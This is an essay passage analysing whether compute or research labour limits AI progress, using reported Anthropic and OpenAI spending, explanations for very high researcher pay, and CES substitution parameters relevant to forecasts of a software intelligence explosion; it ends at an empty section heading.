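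The offers that made headlines were much larger, and two of the largest reported in 2025 came from Meta. The New York Times reported a package of about $250 million over four years for Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher. The Wall Street Journal reported an offer to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, that might have reached $1.5 billion over at least six years, though Meta disputed that account. Anthropic's filing lists smaller packages for founders who run the company. In 2025 Dario Amodei received $17.96 million and Daniela Amodei, the president, received $16.41 million, including the cost of their personal security.

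Record pay offers attract more attention than their effect on cost shares warrants. A package of $250 million over four years costs $62.5 million a year, as much as about 180 junior researchers at $350,000 a year each. If Anthropic had one employee on such a package, that person would account for less than 1% of its personnel costs. It would take dozens of such employees to change labour's share noticeably.

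The cost-share method can handle such differences in pay, as long as companies pay people in proportion to what they contribute. Someone who earns 20 times as much as her colleague then counts as 20 times as much labour, and the total wage bill measures quality-adjusted labour. The resulting elasticity measures the effect of adding 1% more of the same mix of stars and beginners. It doesn't measure the effect of adding 1% more beginners, or of everyone becoming as good as the stars.

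### OpenAI in 2024

In 2024 OpenAI reportedly spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute. In the discussion of his study with Wu, Whitfill called these figures the best data they had and attributed them to an article in The Information, a technology news outlet.

The total is $1.7 billion, so labour's share is 41% and compute's is 59%. These shares fit Davidson's assumption of 0.5 fairly well, since both are within 0.1 of it. With ρ at −0.4, the ceiling would be about 3.8 times the present pace of progress.

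But OpenAI reportedly classed another $3 billion of compute spending as training. Another participant in the discussion noted that this would pay for about 50 models the size of GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship of 2023, and suspected that much of it was really spent on experiments. If we count the $3 billion as research compute, the total rises to $4.7 billion, labour's share falls to 15%, and the ceiling is only 1.5 times the present pace.

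The lower figure fits Denain and Wu's finding that final training runs took up less than a tenth of OpenAI's $5 billion of research and development compute. Counting the other $4.5 billion as research compute gives labour a share of 13%. OpenAI doesn't seem unusual, since Epoch AI finds that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI also spend much more on experiments than on final runs. Epoch's $5 billion total for OpenAI is higher than the $4 billion sum of the two reported figures, possibly because OpenAI had spread the cost of its research compute over time, on a schedule it hasn't disclosed.

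We still can't conclude that labour's elasticity was 0.13 or 0.15. The $700 million covers only salaries, which can be much less than total pay at a technology company. If stock and other benefits had cost OpenAI another $700 million, labour's share would have been 26% with the $3 billion counted as research and 58% without it. But the salary figure may include people who do no research. Some of the compute was used to generate training data, which is arguably closer to manufacturing than to research.

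An earlier estimate, by Cottier and others in 2024, falls somewhere in the middle. Cunningham and colleagues cite it as putting researchers' pay at around a third of the cost of training models. That cost includes the final training runs, so the figure isn't quite pay's share of research spending. On most ways of counting, compute accounts for well over half of the research budget, at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in 2026. If the companies are minimising costs, compute has the larger elasticity, and Davidson's equal split overstates labour's.

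### A gap of nine

A commenter on Whitfill and Wu's study had the opposite impression of which input matters more, guessing that doubling Anthropic's researchers would multiply its research output by 1.5, while doubling its GPUs would multiply it by only 1.18. Taking base-2 logarithms gives elasticities of about 0.58 for labour and 0.24 for compute. These elasticities imply that Anthropic should spend about 2.5 times as much on researchers as on research compute. The commenter estimated that it actually spent 0.28 times as much, about a ninth of the implied ratio.

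If we divide the ratio of elasticities by the ratio of spending, we get the progress from the last dollar spent on researchers relative to the last dollar spent on GPUs. On these numbers, Anthropic could get nine times as much progress from a dollar by moving it from compute to researchers.

If the two elasticities stay constant as the mix of inputs changes, Anthropic's best use of the same budget would have been to raise labour's share from 22% to 71%, which would have made progress about 57% faster. A company racing OpenAI and Google is unlikely to have overlooked such a large gain. But Anthropic would have had to triple its research staff without raising pay or accepting weaker candidates, which may have been the real obstacle.

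Whitfill replied that OpenAI's spending on salaries was 0.7 times its spending on research compute, which reduces the gap to about 3.5. Even with that gap, moving to the best mix of the two would speed up progress by only 16%, and a company could easily miss that when nobody can measure returns accurately.

But the ratio of 0.7 excludes the $3 billion spent on training. The table compares the commenter's two guesses with several versions of the accounts, including Anthropic's from 2026.

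| Spending data | Labour spending ÷ compute spending | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Commenter's estimate for Anthropic | 0.28 | 9 |
| OpenAI 2024, salaries and research compute | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| OpenAI 2024, with training counted as research | 0.18 | 14 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026, personnel costs as recorded | 0.52 | 4.7 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026, with unrecorded share awards | 1.0 | 2.4 |

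In every row, the company spends less on labour relative to compute than the guesses imply. This holds even in the 2026 Anthropic rows, where labour costs include staff who do no research.

The commenter's guesses may be the weakest part of the calculation. The commenter put a question mark after each, and companies don't normally double their researchers while keeping the same GPUs, so there is little experience to base them on. To match a spending ratio of 0.28 with the same overall returns, the guesses would have to be 1.13 for researchers and 1.56 for GPUs, almost the reverse of the original answer. For a ratio of 0.7, they would have to be about 1.26 and 1.40, which don't seem absurd either.

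The accounts could overstate or understate the gap. If the estimate of 0.28 covered only cash pay, and stock made up two-thirds of the total as it did later, the true ratio was nearly 0.8 and the gap about three. But the price of compute in the accounts may be too low. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic says in the filing that it is consistently short of compute and can't meet customer demand. A chip running an experiment can't serve customers, and in the first half of 2026 Anthropic earned nearly $7 of revenue per dollar it spent on compute to serve them. An additional chip would probably earn less than the average one, but the lost revenue still makes research compute cost Anthropic more than the bill for the chips, and including it would widen the gap.

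The commenter suspected that the problem was the assumption that companies optimise. Whitfill agreed that it could be, and suggested that the costs of hiring very quickly, or bulk discounts on chips, might distort the spending. Lack of money is a less likely explanation, at least by 2026. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand at the end of June. Timing may matter more, since Anthropic buys compute 12 to 18 months ahead, so its bill this year partly reflects what it expected last year.

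Cunningham and colleagues' fallback is to treat Anthropic's spending as evidence of what its managers believe. If the managers shared the commenter's view and could hire as many good researchers as they wanted at current pay, they would have little reason to spend so much on chips. They may think compute contributes more than the commenter believes, in which case the cost shares are roughly right and labour's elasticity is low. Or they may agree with the commenter but be unable to find the people, in which case labour's elasticity is higher than its cost share.

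## What else could a high salary or a request for more compute reflect?

A company may pay a researcher a high salary to get a few days' lead over a competitor or to make fundraising easier, and a researcher may ask for more chips mainly because she gets them free. Davidson's argument instead treats the salary as evidence that the researcher adds a lot to progress, and the request as evidence that more chips would add a lot too. Some of the alternative explanations affect only the inference from high pay, while others also distort cost shares, and not all in the same direction.

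### Paying to be slightly ahead

Oliver Sourbut, an AI safety researcher, thinks that AI development is limited mainly by compute, and he doesn't accept high salaries as evidence against this. High pay might mean that more good researchers would speed up progress a lot, but then it would be odd that research staffs are still fairly small. Sourbut finds it more plausible that the best researchers are many times as productive as the rest. But the explanation he prefers is that a company earns far more money if it is slightly better than its competitors.

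On his account, research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running, varies fairly smoothly from one researcher to the next. Each extra researcher working in parallel adds less than the last, and those with poor taste can slow a team down. Profit varies much more sharply, because a company with the best model can charge a high margin that soon disappears once rivals catch up.

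Suppose a researcher speeds up a company by 1%. After a year, the company is 3.65 days ahead of where it would have been without her, so it can release its next model that much sooner. If its yearly revenue is $65 billion, and a tenth of that depends on having a better model than anyone else, each day of lead is worth about $18 million. Her year's work is then worth about $65 million, slightly more than the yearly value of the package Meta reportedly offered Matt Deitke.

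Few people could speed up a whole company by 1%, but the same arithmetic applies to ordinary researchers. If the company has 1,000 researchers and the output elasticity of labour is only 0.1, hiring one more speeds it up by 0.01%, which is worth $650,000 a year. The company could profitably pay that researcher half a million dollars even though compute is by far the more important input.

The figure of a tenth is a guess, and a day could be worth much more when the race is close. Suppose a company can charge a premium only until a rival matches its model. A gain of 3.65 days lengthens the premium period by 6% if the rival needs 60 days to catch up, but by more than a third if it needs ten. The same gain puts a company that would have finished three days behind slightly ahead, so it earns a premium it would otherwise have missed. Economists call this payoff convex because it is flat while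 the company is behind and rises once it takes the lead.

Sourbut points to the steep fall in the price of AI output, as one would expect if companies lose their margins as soon as rivals catch up. He admits that better algorithms would also lower prices. He also notes that a few new competitors with enough capital have appeared each year, which would be surprising if success depended on a handful of irreplaceable people.

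But a lead is worth the same however the company gets it. If a 1% faster pace is worth $65 million, the company should pay up to that much for chips that produce it, just as it would for a researcher. In the derivation by Cunningham and colleagues, the monetary value of progress cancels out of the cost shares because it affects both inputs equally. So Sourbut's argument weakens the inference from high salaries, but it doesn't explain why a company would spend a larger or smaller fraction of its research budget on people.

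It also gives no reason, by itself, to think that compute is the scarcer input. Sourbut bases that claim on his view that experiments are a major input in many kinds of research, and on the fact that AI companies spend far more on compute than they earn. A race for small leads could also explain that spending.

### Stars and the compute they direct

Very large differences in pay can come from small differences in skill, as the economist Sherwin Rosen explained in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981). If a surgeon saves 10% more patients than her colleagues, most people will pay over 10% more for her, because several visits to a worse surgeon are no substitute. Technology can magnify the effect. A recording lets one singer reach millions of listeners at little extra cost, so the best singers can take most of the market even if they are only slightly better than the rest.

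In AI research, a person's value grows with the compute they direct, much as a performer's grows with the size of the audience. If a research lead directs $1 billion of compute a year, someone who would get 5% more out of it is worth $50 million a year more to the company. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, an article on the market for AI engineers, similarly calls high salaries rational for companies that plan to spend tens of billions of dollars. It also reports that OpenAI has paid retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million. A bonus of that size for someone who directs $1 billion of compute pays for itself if she uses the compute 0.15% better than her replacement would.

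Pay of this kind is high because the company has so much expensive compute to direct. It reflects the value of putting the best available person in charge, which is a poor guide to the value of more staff. Once every large project has an excellent lead, another equally able person might still be useful, but the company wouldn't pay $50 million for her because there would be no comparable project left for her to improve.

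A star researcher's salary can't show that a vast increase in research labour would speed up AI progress, even if all of that labour were as good as hers. Most of her value comes from directing a stock of compute, and a million copies of her would have to share that stock, so they would not add a million times what she earns.

Companies may also overpay for reputation. Sourbut notes that a researcher's taste is hard to judge before hiring, so companies compete for the few people whose taste is already obvious. Others may be nearly as good but lack famous results to prove it. If so, the high salaries of star researchers reflect a shortage of reliable information about talent as well as a shortage of talent.

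### Investors and rivals

Part of a famous researcher's value to a company may come from impressing investors who can't judge talent for themselves, rather than from her research. If the company sells $10 billion of new shares and her presence raises the price by 1%, the existing owners keep about $100 million of equity that would otherwise have gone to the new investors.

A commenter on Forethought's note argued that high pay for a famous researcher is partly a way to get more compute, because the money she attracts will pay for chips. They added that researchers with famous results are rare because compute is scarce and few people get enough of it to build a reputation. On this view, a high salary would reflect a shortage of compute.

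Hiring from a rival also benefits a company by slowing the rival down, though the move adds little to the field's progress. Suppose a researcher would speed up either of two equal companies by 0.1%. When she moves from one to the other, her old employer slows down by 0.1% and her new one speeds up by the same amount. Their combined pace stays the same, but the difference between them shifts by 0.2% in the new employer's favor. If profit depends only on that difference, she is worth twice as much to her new employer as a similar researcher from outside the industry.

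A researcher who changes employers may also know which of her old employer's experiments failed and which methods worked. That could save the new employer months of work and a great deal of compute, but most of that work would have repeated research the field had already done. The saving therefore matters much less for forecasting how fast the best AI systems will improve than it does to the company.

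These explanations apply much better to stars than to ordinary staff. Hiring someone straight from university doesn't take her from a rival, and investors won't have heard of her. The roughly $350,000 a year that junior research scientists earn at leading companies is therefore better evidence that research labour is useful than any package worth a hundred times as much. But as the example with an elasticity of 0.1 shows, labour could still be much less important than compute.

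### If companies are paying for quality

If companies pay mainly for better researchers and would gain little from having more of them, that would still matter to a forecaster who expects AI systems to become better researchers than any person. If slightly better judgement about how to use $1 billion of compute is worth $50 million a year, much better judgement should be worth more. A company could also apply that judgement to every experiment, including the thousands that its best researchers have no time to look at.

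Sourbut suspects that AI systems could have only slightly better research taste than the best human teams, because progress depends so heavily on how many experiments a company can run. Adding more or better automated researchers would then bring steeply diminishing returns. But he thinks they might give their owner something close to a monopoly, by keeping the most profitable models out of competitors' reach. Automated research could therefore be extremely valuable to one company while hardly changing the pace of the field.

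Salaries can't settle this disagreement, because a company can bid only for ability that some researcher already has. At most, salaries show how much more a company will pay for the best available researcher than for a good one.

Others discussing Forethought's note thought that companies might be spending too little on people. One pointed out that salaries had come within a factor of ten of spending on compute, at least at Meta. Another was unsure what to make of this, since Meta didn't seem especially rational about AI and might be trying to make up for years of bad decisions. Someone replied that they leaned towards thinking Meta was being sensible and that AI companies had underspent on labour for reasons of history and culture.

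The reply's author expected much of the benefit of talent to come from fairly ordinary work, such as running many experiments efficiently and making straightforward improvements to existing ideas. If so, companies could gain from hiring more good people as well as from outbidding one another for stars, and labour's cost share would understate its elasticity. The author gave no evidence that history or culture had held back spending on labour. But companies could underspend for years without correcting it, because even one that spends several times too little on labour relative to compute may be only modestly slower than it could be.

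### Asking for something free

A researcher who asks for compute usually doesn't pay for it. A team's first 100 GPUs might add research worth $10 million a year, the second 100 might add $9 million, and so on, until the eleventh hundred adds nothing. At $20,000 per GPU, each hundred costs the company $2 million. The company should give the team 900 GPUs, because the ninth hundred is worth exactly what it costs. But the team has a use for 1,000, and will keep asking until it gets them. The extra 100 would add research worth $1 million and cost the company $2 million.

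Requests for more compute would therefore be normal even at a company that had exactly the right amount. Researchers may also ask for more than they can use if they expect managers to cut every request. And some researchers want the chips for AI coding assistants, which supply labour, rather than for experiments.

For a similar reason, busy chips are weak evidence of a compute bottleneck. In a discussion published by the technology and policy newsletter ChinaTalk, AI compute researcher Lennart Heim described research and deployment as competing for compute inside leading AI companies. A reader objected that each research team has a preset compute budget and always queues enough experiments to use nearly all of it. Such a team will keep its chips busy even if the last experiment in the queue is barely worth running.

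A request for more chips is still evidence against a hard bottleneck in labour, but researchers who get chips for free will request more even if they expect only a small benefit.

### What a company gives up

We can learn more from what a company gives up to grant a request than from the request itself, which may only reflect a researcher's enthusiasm. Suppose a chip costs $20,000 a year but could bring in $60,000 a year by serving customers, after any other costs. If the company uses it for experiments instead, its managers must expect the research to be worth at least $60,000.

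Anthropic seems to make this sacrifice on a large scale. It says it can't meet customer demand, yet in the first half of 2026 it spent about two and a half times as much on compute for training, research and internal use as on serving customers. Some of that compute trained the models it sells, so not all of it was a sacrifice for experiments. But Anthropic could have used some of it to serve more customers, and evidently thought research would bring in more money in the long run.

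If research teams have fixed budgets, as the reader's objection in ChinaTalk suggests, starting an experiment doesn't immediately take chips away from customers. The trade-off happens when the budgets are set, because customers can't use the chips assigned to research. Lost revenue also depends on the time of day. The ChinaTalk discussion raised the possibility that companies run experiments at night, when fewer people use ChatGPT. An experiment that runs only on otherwise idle chips costs the company almost no revenue, so the decision to run it is little evidence of its value.

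Companies also have to choose between research projects. In 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion to bring back Noam Shazeer, a pioneering AI researcher who had left to start his own company, according to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*. Less than two years later, he told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project. He left for OpenAI soon afterwards.

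If Google's managers knew they might lose Shazeer, they must have valued the other project's use of those chips very highly. But they may not have expected him to leave, and he may have had other reasons for leaving. The story is clearer evidence that a high salary doesn't mean compute is plentiful, because Google was willing to pay an extraordinary sum for one person when it didn't have enough compute for all its important projects.

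### When companies can't buy enough chips

A company normally keeps buying chips until the last one is worth no more than its price. If suppliers can't deliver enough, the company has to stop sooner, and another chip would be worth more than the price it pays. Compute's cost share then understates its elasticity. The same happens if the company can get chips but lacks a data centre with enough electricity to run them.

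There were many signs of such a shortage in 2026. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) estimated trends in the world's capacity to run AI models and found that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Fakti's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations* reports that demand for AMD's chips exceeded what the company could supply, and that the memory-chip maker Micron had already contracted more than three-quarters of its deliveries for the 2027 financial year.

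Smaller companies had to take what they could find. According to Hindustan Times, established suppliers wanted multi-year contracts and larger down payments, and some start-ups turned to providers with poor security or weak infrastructure. One broker visited a promising new data centre in rural America and found the servers in what looked like a converted chicken coop. Arcee, a start-up that builds openly available models, lost a deal for money and compute when its partner's data centre was late.

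Rising prices can make a company's accounts misleading even if it can get all the chips it wants. By October 2026 the cost of renting Nvidia's H100 chips on a one-year contract had risen 60% in a year, according to figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis cited in Hindustan Times. A company that had signed a longer contract a year earlier would still be paying the old price, so its accounts would understate what the chips were now worth to anyone who could rent them out.

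We can use Anthropic's accounts to see how much this could matter. Labour made up 34% of research spending in the first half of 2026, using recorded personnel costs and counting everyone on the payroll as a researcher. If each dollar of compute was really worth $1.60, labour's share would fall to about a quarter. This is only an illustration, since Anthropic uses many kinds of chips and signed contracts at different times. But the adjustment is about as large as some of the disagreements over how to count stock.

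The shortage may not last. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden excess of supply. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic had returned some chips, and SpaceX, which rents out part of its computing power, had cut the rental price of Nvidia's Blackwell chips by almost 30%. By December, brokers were suggesting that some developers had committed to more computing power than they needed, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*.

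These reports come mainly from people who buy, sell or comment on chips, and one part of the market can have too many chips while another has too few. For example, Anthropic may have returned expensive chips because it had found cheaper ones. But if prices are falling, a company that signed a long contract when chips were scarce will record a higher cost for its compute than it would now pay to replace it, so compute's cost share will overstate its elasticity rather than understate it.

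A shortage can also cause companies to buy more than they need. A company that can't be sure of getting chips next year may commit to buying them now, and may also be glad to keep them from a competitor. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has warned that several chipmakers are planning around the same few large customers, Fakti reports. His warning was about suppliers' expectations, but a forecaster who adds up announced orders could make a similar mistake, because some of those orders are insurance against a shortage and some of the data centres may never open.

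### Slow hiring and bulk discounts

Companies can have similar trouble with labour, as Whitfill suggested. A company can recruit and train only so many people in a year, partly because its current researchers must interview candidates and help new hires settle in. Until it has all the researchers it wants, labour's cost share understates its elasticity.

Hiring can cost a company more than the new researchers' salaries, even when there are plenty of candidates. Suppose a company employs 1,000 researchers at $1 million each and can attract ten more only by offering $1.05 million. If it has to raise everyone else's pay to match, the ten new researchers add $60.5 million to its yearly costs, or about $6 million each. The company may stop hiring even if another researcher would be worth several million dollars a year to it, although its average pay is only about $1 million.

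A company can avoid raising everyone's pay by offering individual packages and one-off bonuses. This may be another reason a few researchers receive enormous offers. If hiring several ordinary researchers would require raising its whole pay scale, a company may prefer to spend the money on one star, even if the ordinary researchers would have contributed more in total.

Bulk discounts can make compute's share of costs higher than its elasticity, whereas a shortage of chips does the opposite. Take the imaginary lab with $300 million of labour and 10,000 chips at an average of $20,000 each. If a discount for large orders lets it buy another chip for $15,000, it will keep buying until the last chip is worth only $15,000. Compute is then 40% of the lab's costs, but its elasticity is only 33%. If a company has to rent extra chips at a premium, the next chip costs more than the average one, so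 compute's share of costs is lower than its elasticity.

Outsiders don't know how large such discounts are, or how much an extra researcher is worth at a company that can't hire quickly enough. The overall error is therefore hard to work out, even if each separate error has a clear direction.

The errors can also cancel. If a dollar of compute in Anthropic's accounts is worth $1.60 and a dollar of labour is worth $1.50, labour's share falls only from 34% to 33%. If only labour is worth more than its recorded cost, the share rises to 44%. A forecaster who corrects for a shortage of chips but not of researchers could therefore be further from the truth than one who uses the original accounts.

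| Distortion | Input affected | Direction of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Large profits from a small lead | Both | Pay and chip purchases overstate the effect on progress, but cost shares don't change |
| Very high pay for a few stars | Labour | Pay overstates the value of more staff |
| Famous hires that attract investors | Labour | Pay overstates the value of research |
| Hiring that weakens a rival | Labour | Pay overstates the gain to the field |
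| Too little spending on staff out of habit | Labour | Cost share understates elasticity |
| Slow hiring, or pay rises that have to go to everyone | Labour | Cost share understates elasticity |
| Free compute inside the company | Compute | Requests overstate marginal value |
| Chips requested for AI assistants | Both | Requests overstate the need for experiments and hide demand for labour |
| Shortage of chips or power | Compute | Cost share understates elasticity |
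| Old contracts when chip prices have risen | Compute | Cost share understates elasticity |
| Old contracts when chip prices have fallen | Compute | Cost share overstates elasticity |
| Buying more chips than needed, as insurance | Compute | Cost share overstates elasticity |
| Bulk discounts | Compute | Cost share overstates elasticity |

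## If both inputs are valuable today, how far could more labour alone speed up progress?

Even if a forecaster could correct a company's accounts for all of these errors, and found that labour and compute each had an output elasticity of exactly 0.5, she still wouldn't know how much a thousand times as much labour would speed up progress. The pace might only double if labour is a poor substitute for compute, or rise thirtyfold if it is a good one.

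### One slope, many ceilings

The CES formula is easier to use if we measure both inputs as multiples of what the company has today. Let k be compute and m be labour on that scale, so that both equal 1 now, and let ε again stand for compute's elasticity today. The pace of progress, as a multiple of today's pace, is then

[εk^ρ + (1 − ε)m^ρ]^(1/ρ)

This is the original formula with ε in place of the weight α. The value of α depends on the units we use to count chips and researchers, but ε does not. Under the assumptions of the cost-share method, ε is compute's share of the research budget.

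If compute stays fixed, k is 1, and the pace is [ε + (1 − ε)m^ρ]^(1/ρ). When ρ is negative, m^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so the pace approaches a ceiling of ε^(1/ρ). With ρ at −0.4, for example, m^ρ is 0.40 for ten times the labour, 0.06 for a thousand times and 0.004 for a million times. When ρ is 0, the formula becomes m^(1 − ε), which has no ceiling.

The table gives the pace of progress, as a multiple of today's, when both elasticities start at 0.5 and compute stays fixed.

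| ρ | σ | 10% more labour | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.048 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 1.048 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 1.049 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.049 | 3.2 | 32 | No ceiling |

In every row, a company that hired 10% more researchers would speed up by 4.8% or 4.9%, a difference no manager could detect. An additional researcher is worth the same in every row, and so is an additional chip. High salaries and requests for compute are therefore just as consistent with unlimited labour only doubling the pace of progress as with there being no limit to how much labour could speed it up.

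The rows differ because ρ determines how fast labour's elasticity falls as labour grows. With ρ at −0.4, the elasticity falls from 0.50 to about 0.28 with ten times the labour and to 0.14 with a hundred times. With a hundred times the labour, it would fall to 0.01 if ρ were −1 but stay at 0.50 if ρ were 0.

When the maximum pace is high, even reaching half of it can take far more labour than the company has. It needs about 17 times its present labour if ρ is −0.4, and nearly 14,000 times if ρ is −0.2.

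### The effect of compute's share

The table compares Davidson's equal split with the compute shares of 59% and 85% from OpenAI's reported spending for 2024, the higher of which counts training as research. It gives the ceiling for each share:

| Compute's share | ρ = −1 | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5.7 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 59% | 1.7 | 3.8 | 14 | 200 |
| 85% | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 5 |

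Two forecasters who agreed that ρ was −0.2 could therefore disagree about whether unlimited labour would make progress twice as fast or 32 times as fast. If compute's share were 85%, a thousand times the labour would raise the pace only 2.8 times even if ρ were 0, where there is no ceiling.

### A number borrowed from factories

Much of the argument over ρ began with Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, which doubts that AI systems could speed up their own development for long without more chips. Epoch's researchers said they knew of no good estimate of how well labour replaces experiments in AI research, so they looked at other parts of the economy, where inputs are often complements. They gave the example of American manufacturing, with σ at 0.7, and concluded that at such a value, any acceleration driven by software alone would end before efficiency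 had improved tenfold.

Davidson wasn't sure where "tenfold" came from. He thought it might come from the limit on the pace of progress, which is about six times the present pace, but that doesn't limit the total improvement. A company that kept up that pace for long enough could improve its algorithms by any amount.

Diminishing returns could be the missing step. Suppose that research effort must grow in proportion to efficiency to keep progress at a steady rate, as in the rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues. If effort can rise at most 5.7-fold, progress will have slowed to today's rate by the time efficiency has risen 5.7-fold, which is less than tenfold. Epoch doesn't show its working, but this assumption would fit its earlier finding that, if labour were the only input, a runaway feedback loop would be about as likely as not.

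The figure of 0.7 comes from Oberfield and Raval (2014), *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, which estimates how readily American manufacturing as a whole substitutes between labour and capital, such as machinery, when their relative price changes. They built the estimate from data on individual plants, because substitution happens both when a plant changes its own mix of inputs and when production moves between plants with different mixes. They found that the overall elasticity had been stable at about 0.7 since 1970.

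The final version, Oberfield and Raval (2021), gives a lower elasticity of between 0.5 and 0.7, with a slight decline since 1970. That corresponds to a ρ between −1 and −0.43 and, with equal shares, a ceiling between 2 and 5. If manufacturing is a good guide to AI research, these estimates justify somewhat more scepticism than Epoch showed.

But it may not be a good guide. The 2014 paper also found a substantially higher elasticity in less-developed countries, so σ can vary a lot even within manufacturing. Davidson had heard that economists' estimates of ρ across the economy run from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between about 2 and about 100.

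Epoch noted that in AI, both experimental compute and software efficiency have grown three- to fourfold a year, faster than in other areas of software. This suggests that compute helps produce software progress but, as Epoch concedes, doesn't show whether labour could replace compute. Epoch also pointed out that scientists have already automated much of their work with programming libraries, laboratory equipment and AI coding tools, yet research has not sped up dramatically. That is consistent with the remaining tasks limiting the overall pace, although it concerns tasks within research and doesn't directly compare thinking with experiments.

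Epoch calls all this evidence low-quality and accepts that σ could be 1 or more in AI research. It concludes that a software intelligence explosion should count as unlikely until there is better evidence.

### Why Davidson expects a higher ceiling

Davidson's most direct objection is that the ceilings are too low. He finds it implausible that trillions of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, and somewhat implausible that they would speed it up less than 30-fold. With equal shares, speed-up limits of 10 and 30 correspond to ρ of about −0.3 and −0.2.

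He arrived at these limits by considering, partly in conversation with AI researchers, what abundant labour could do. It could save compute on experiments, generate much better ideas and optimise every layer of the software. He argues that a washing machine factory has few such opportunities. Its managers can also optimise every stage of production, but they would gain much less, and they have no equivalent of testing an idea on a small model first.

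This is a reasonable way to form an opinion about the ceiling, but Davidson starts with a judgement about the maximum speed and works out ρ from it, so ρ is not independent evidence for that maximum. His value for ρ also assumes that labour and compute have equal shares. A ceiling of 30 requires ρ to be about −0.16 if compute's share is 59%, and about −0.05 if it is 85%. Davidson says a sceptic could simply accept a low maximum speed, and he considers that position worth exploring.

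Davidson's objection to extrapolation holds whatever the maximum is. Over the twofold range typical of economists' data, a ρ of −0.4 and one of −0.2 give almost the same output, so a small measurement error could change the estimated ceiling from 6 to 32. Nobody has tested the CES formula over several orders of magnitude. As far as he knows, economists use it mainly for its convenient theoretical properties.

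But the ceiling could also be lower than the formula suggests. Suppose the pace rises with the square root of labour until a company has ten times as much labour as now, and then stops rising. Labour's elasticity today would be 0.5, and modest increases in staff would give the same result as Cobb-Douglas, but the pace could never exceed about 3.2 times today's. According to an automatic summary, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* similarly warns that models that predict an explosion, when applied far outside the range of past data, can overstate what more researchers would achieve.

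Davidson cites a survey to show how much an estimate based only on the number of workers could miss. Eight AI researchers guessed how much progress would speed up if everyone at a company went from being as good as its median employee to being as good as its best. Their median guess was a factor of six, slightly above the ceiling of 5.7 for *unlimited* labour. If that guess is anywhere near right, it is a mistake to treat talent as just a larger quantity of labour.

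Treating compute as fixed may be a mistake. If better researchers learn twice as much from each experiment, the company is in roughly the same position as if it had twice as many chips. In the formula, k becomes 2 and the ceiling doubles, whatever the value of ρ. More efficient algorithms could have the same effect.

Sceptics doubt that this escape is available. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* suggests that experiments probably matter a great deal for efficiency and that the compute they require may not fall much. Whitfill and Wu get opposite answers from AI companies' own data, with σ at about 2.6 when they count compute and about zero when they count near-frontier experiments.

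### Changing how research works

Estimates of ρ tend to be closer to 0 over longer periods, and Cobb-Douglas describes long-run economic growth fairly well. Davidson takes an explanation from the economist Chad Jones. If a factory suddenly doubles its workforce without adding machines, the workers get in one another's way. Over time, its managers find ways of working that suit a larger staff, and the shortage of machines matters less.

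A company with millions of AI researchers might go through the same process. At first, most of them would have little to do while they waited for experiments. Then they would reorganise research to make use of so much labour. Davidson thinks very fast AI systems might do this in days or weeks, where people would take years or decades. The period when compute held them back might be so brief that an observer would hardly notice it.

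For similar reasons, he doubts that one ρ applies to all AI research. A company might improve its systems by extrapolating from small experiments, designing better experiments, using AI to generate training data, or writing better *scaffolding*, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. These methods may need different amounts of compute. In the CES formula with a negative ρ, a shortage of one input limits progress, however plentiful the other is. But a company that can choose between methods will use whichever makes the best use of plentiful labour.

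This is a serious argument against borrowing a short-run σ from factories, but it is weaker support for a ρ near 0. Oberfield and Raval's method already counts some of this flexibility, since it includes shifts of production between plants, and their estimate is still below 1. The long-run evidence also comes from economies where capital kept growing, whereas the forecast is about a fixed stock of chips. New ways of doing AI research also have to be tested, and if the tests need large experiments, limited compute could slow the reorganisation too.

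Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* puts much more weight than the optimists do on limits from experimental compute and real-world data. Even if a company could substitute research labour for compute, it could still lack information that it can get only by using its systems in the real world.

### Limits that the formula leaves out

Davidson raised another possible limit in the discussion of his note. Suppose each round of experiments depends on the results of the one before, and no round can finish in less than a week. The company can then complete at most 52 rounds a year, however many researchers it has, and more chips won't help unless they make each round shorter. Time is the scarce input here, so even a correct value of σ for labour and compute would not capture this limit.

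He sketched a formula in which progress rises almost in proportion to research effort at first and then flattens sharply, but he didn't find it convincing. It would imply that extra research in other sciences becomes nearly pointless beyond some level, which he says has never happened. The formula also needs a carefully chosen constant to imply that a company of slow, weak researchers would progress much more slowly than OpenAI, but that a company of superhuman researchers wouldn't progress much faster.

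The commenter who had criticised Davidson's starting point suggested a different model. More compute always helps, but labour can only multiply what the compute achieves, up to a maximum that hardly depends on the amount of compute. This model could cap progress with unlimited labour at ten times today's pace without implying that a company with good researchers and almost no compute would be nearly as fast as a modern one. Oddly, it also implies that if a company kept increasing compute and labour together, further labour would eventually add nothing.

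Davidson found this less odd than the commenter did. He suggested that, as models grow, experiments a billionth of their size might teach researchers nothing, and that there may be a point beyond which researchers can't improve the design of their experiments any further. He thought neither limit was likely to matter until progress was ten times as fast as it is now. Today's salaries can show that companies haven't reached such a limit, but not how close they are.

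### A range from −0.2 to 0

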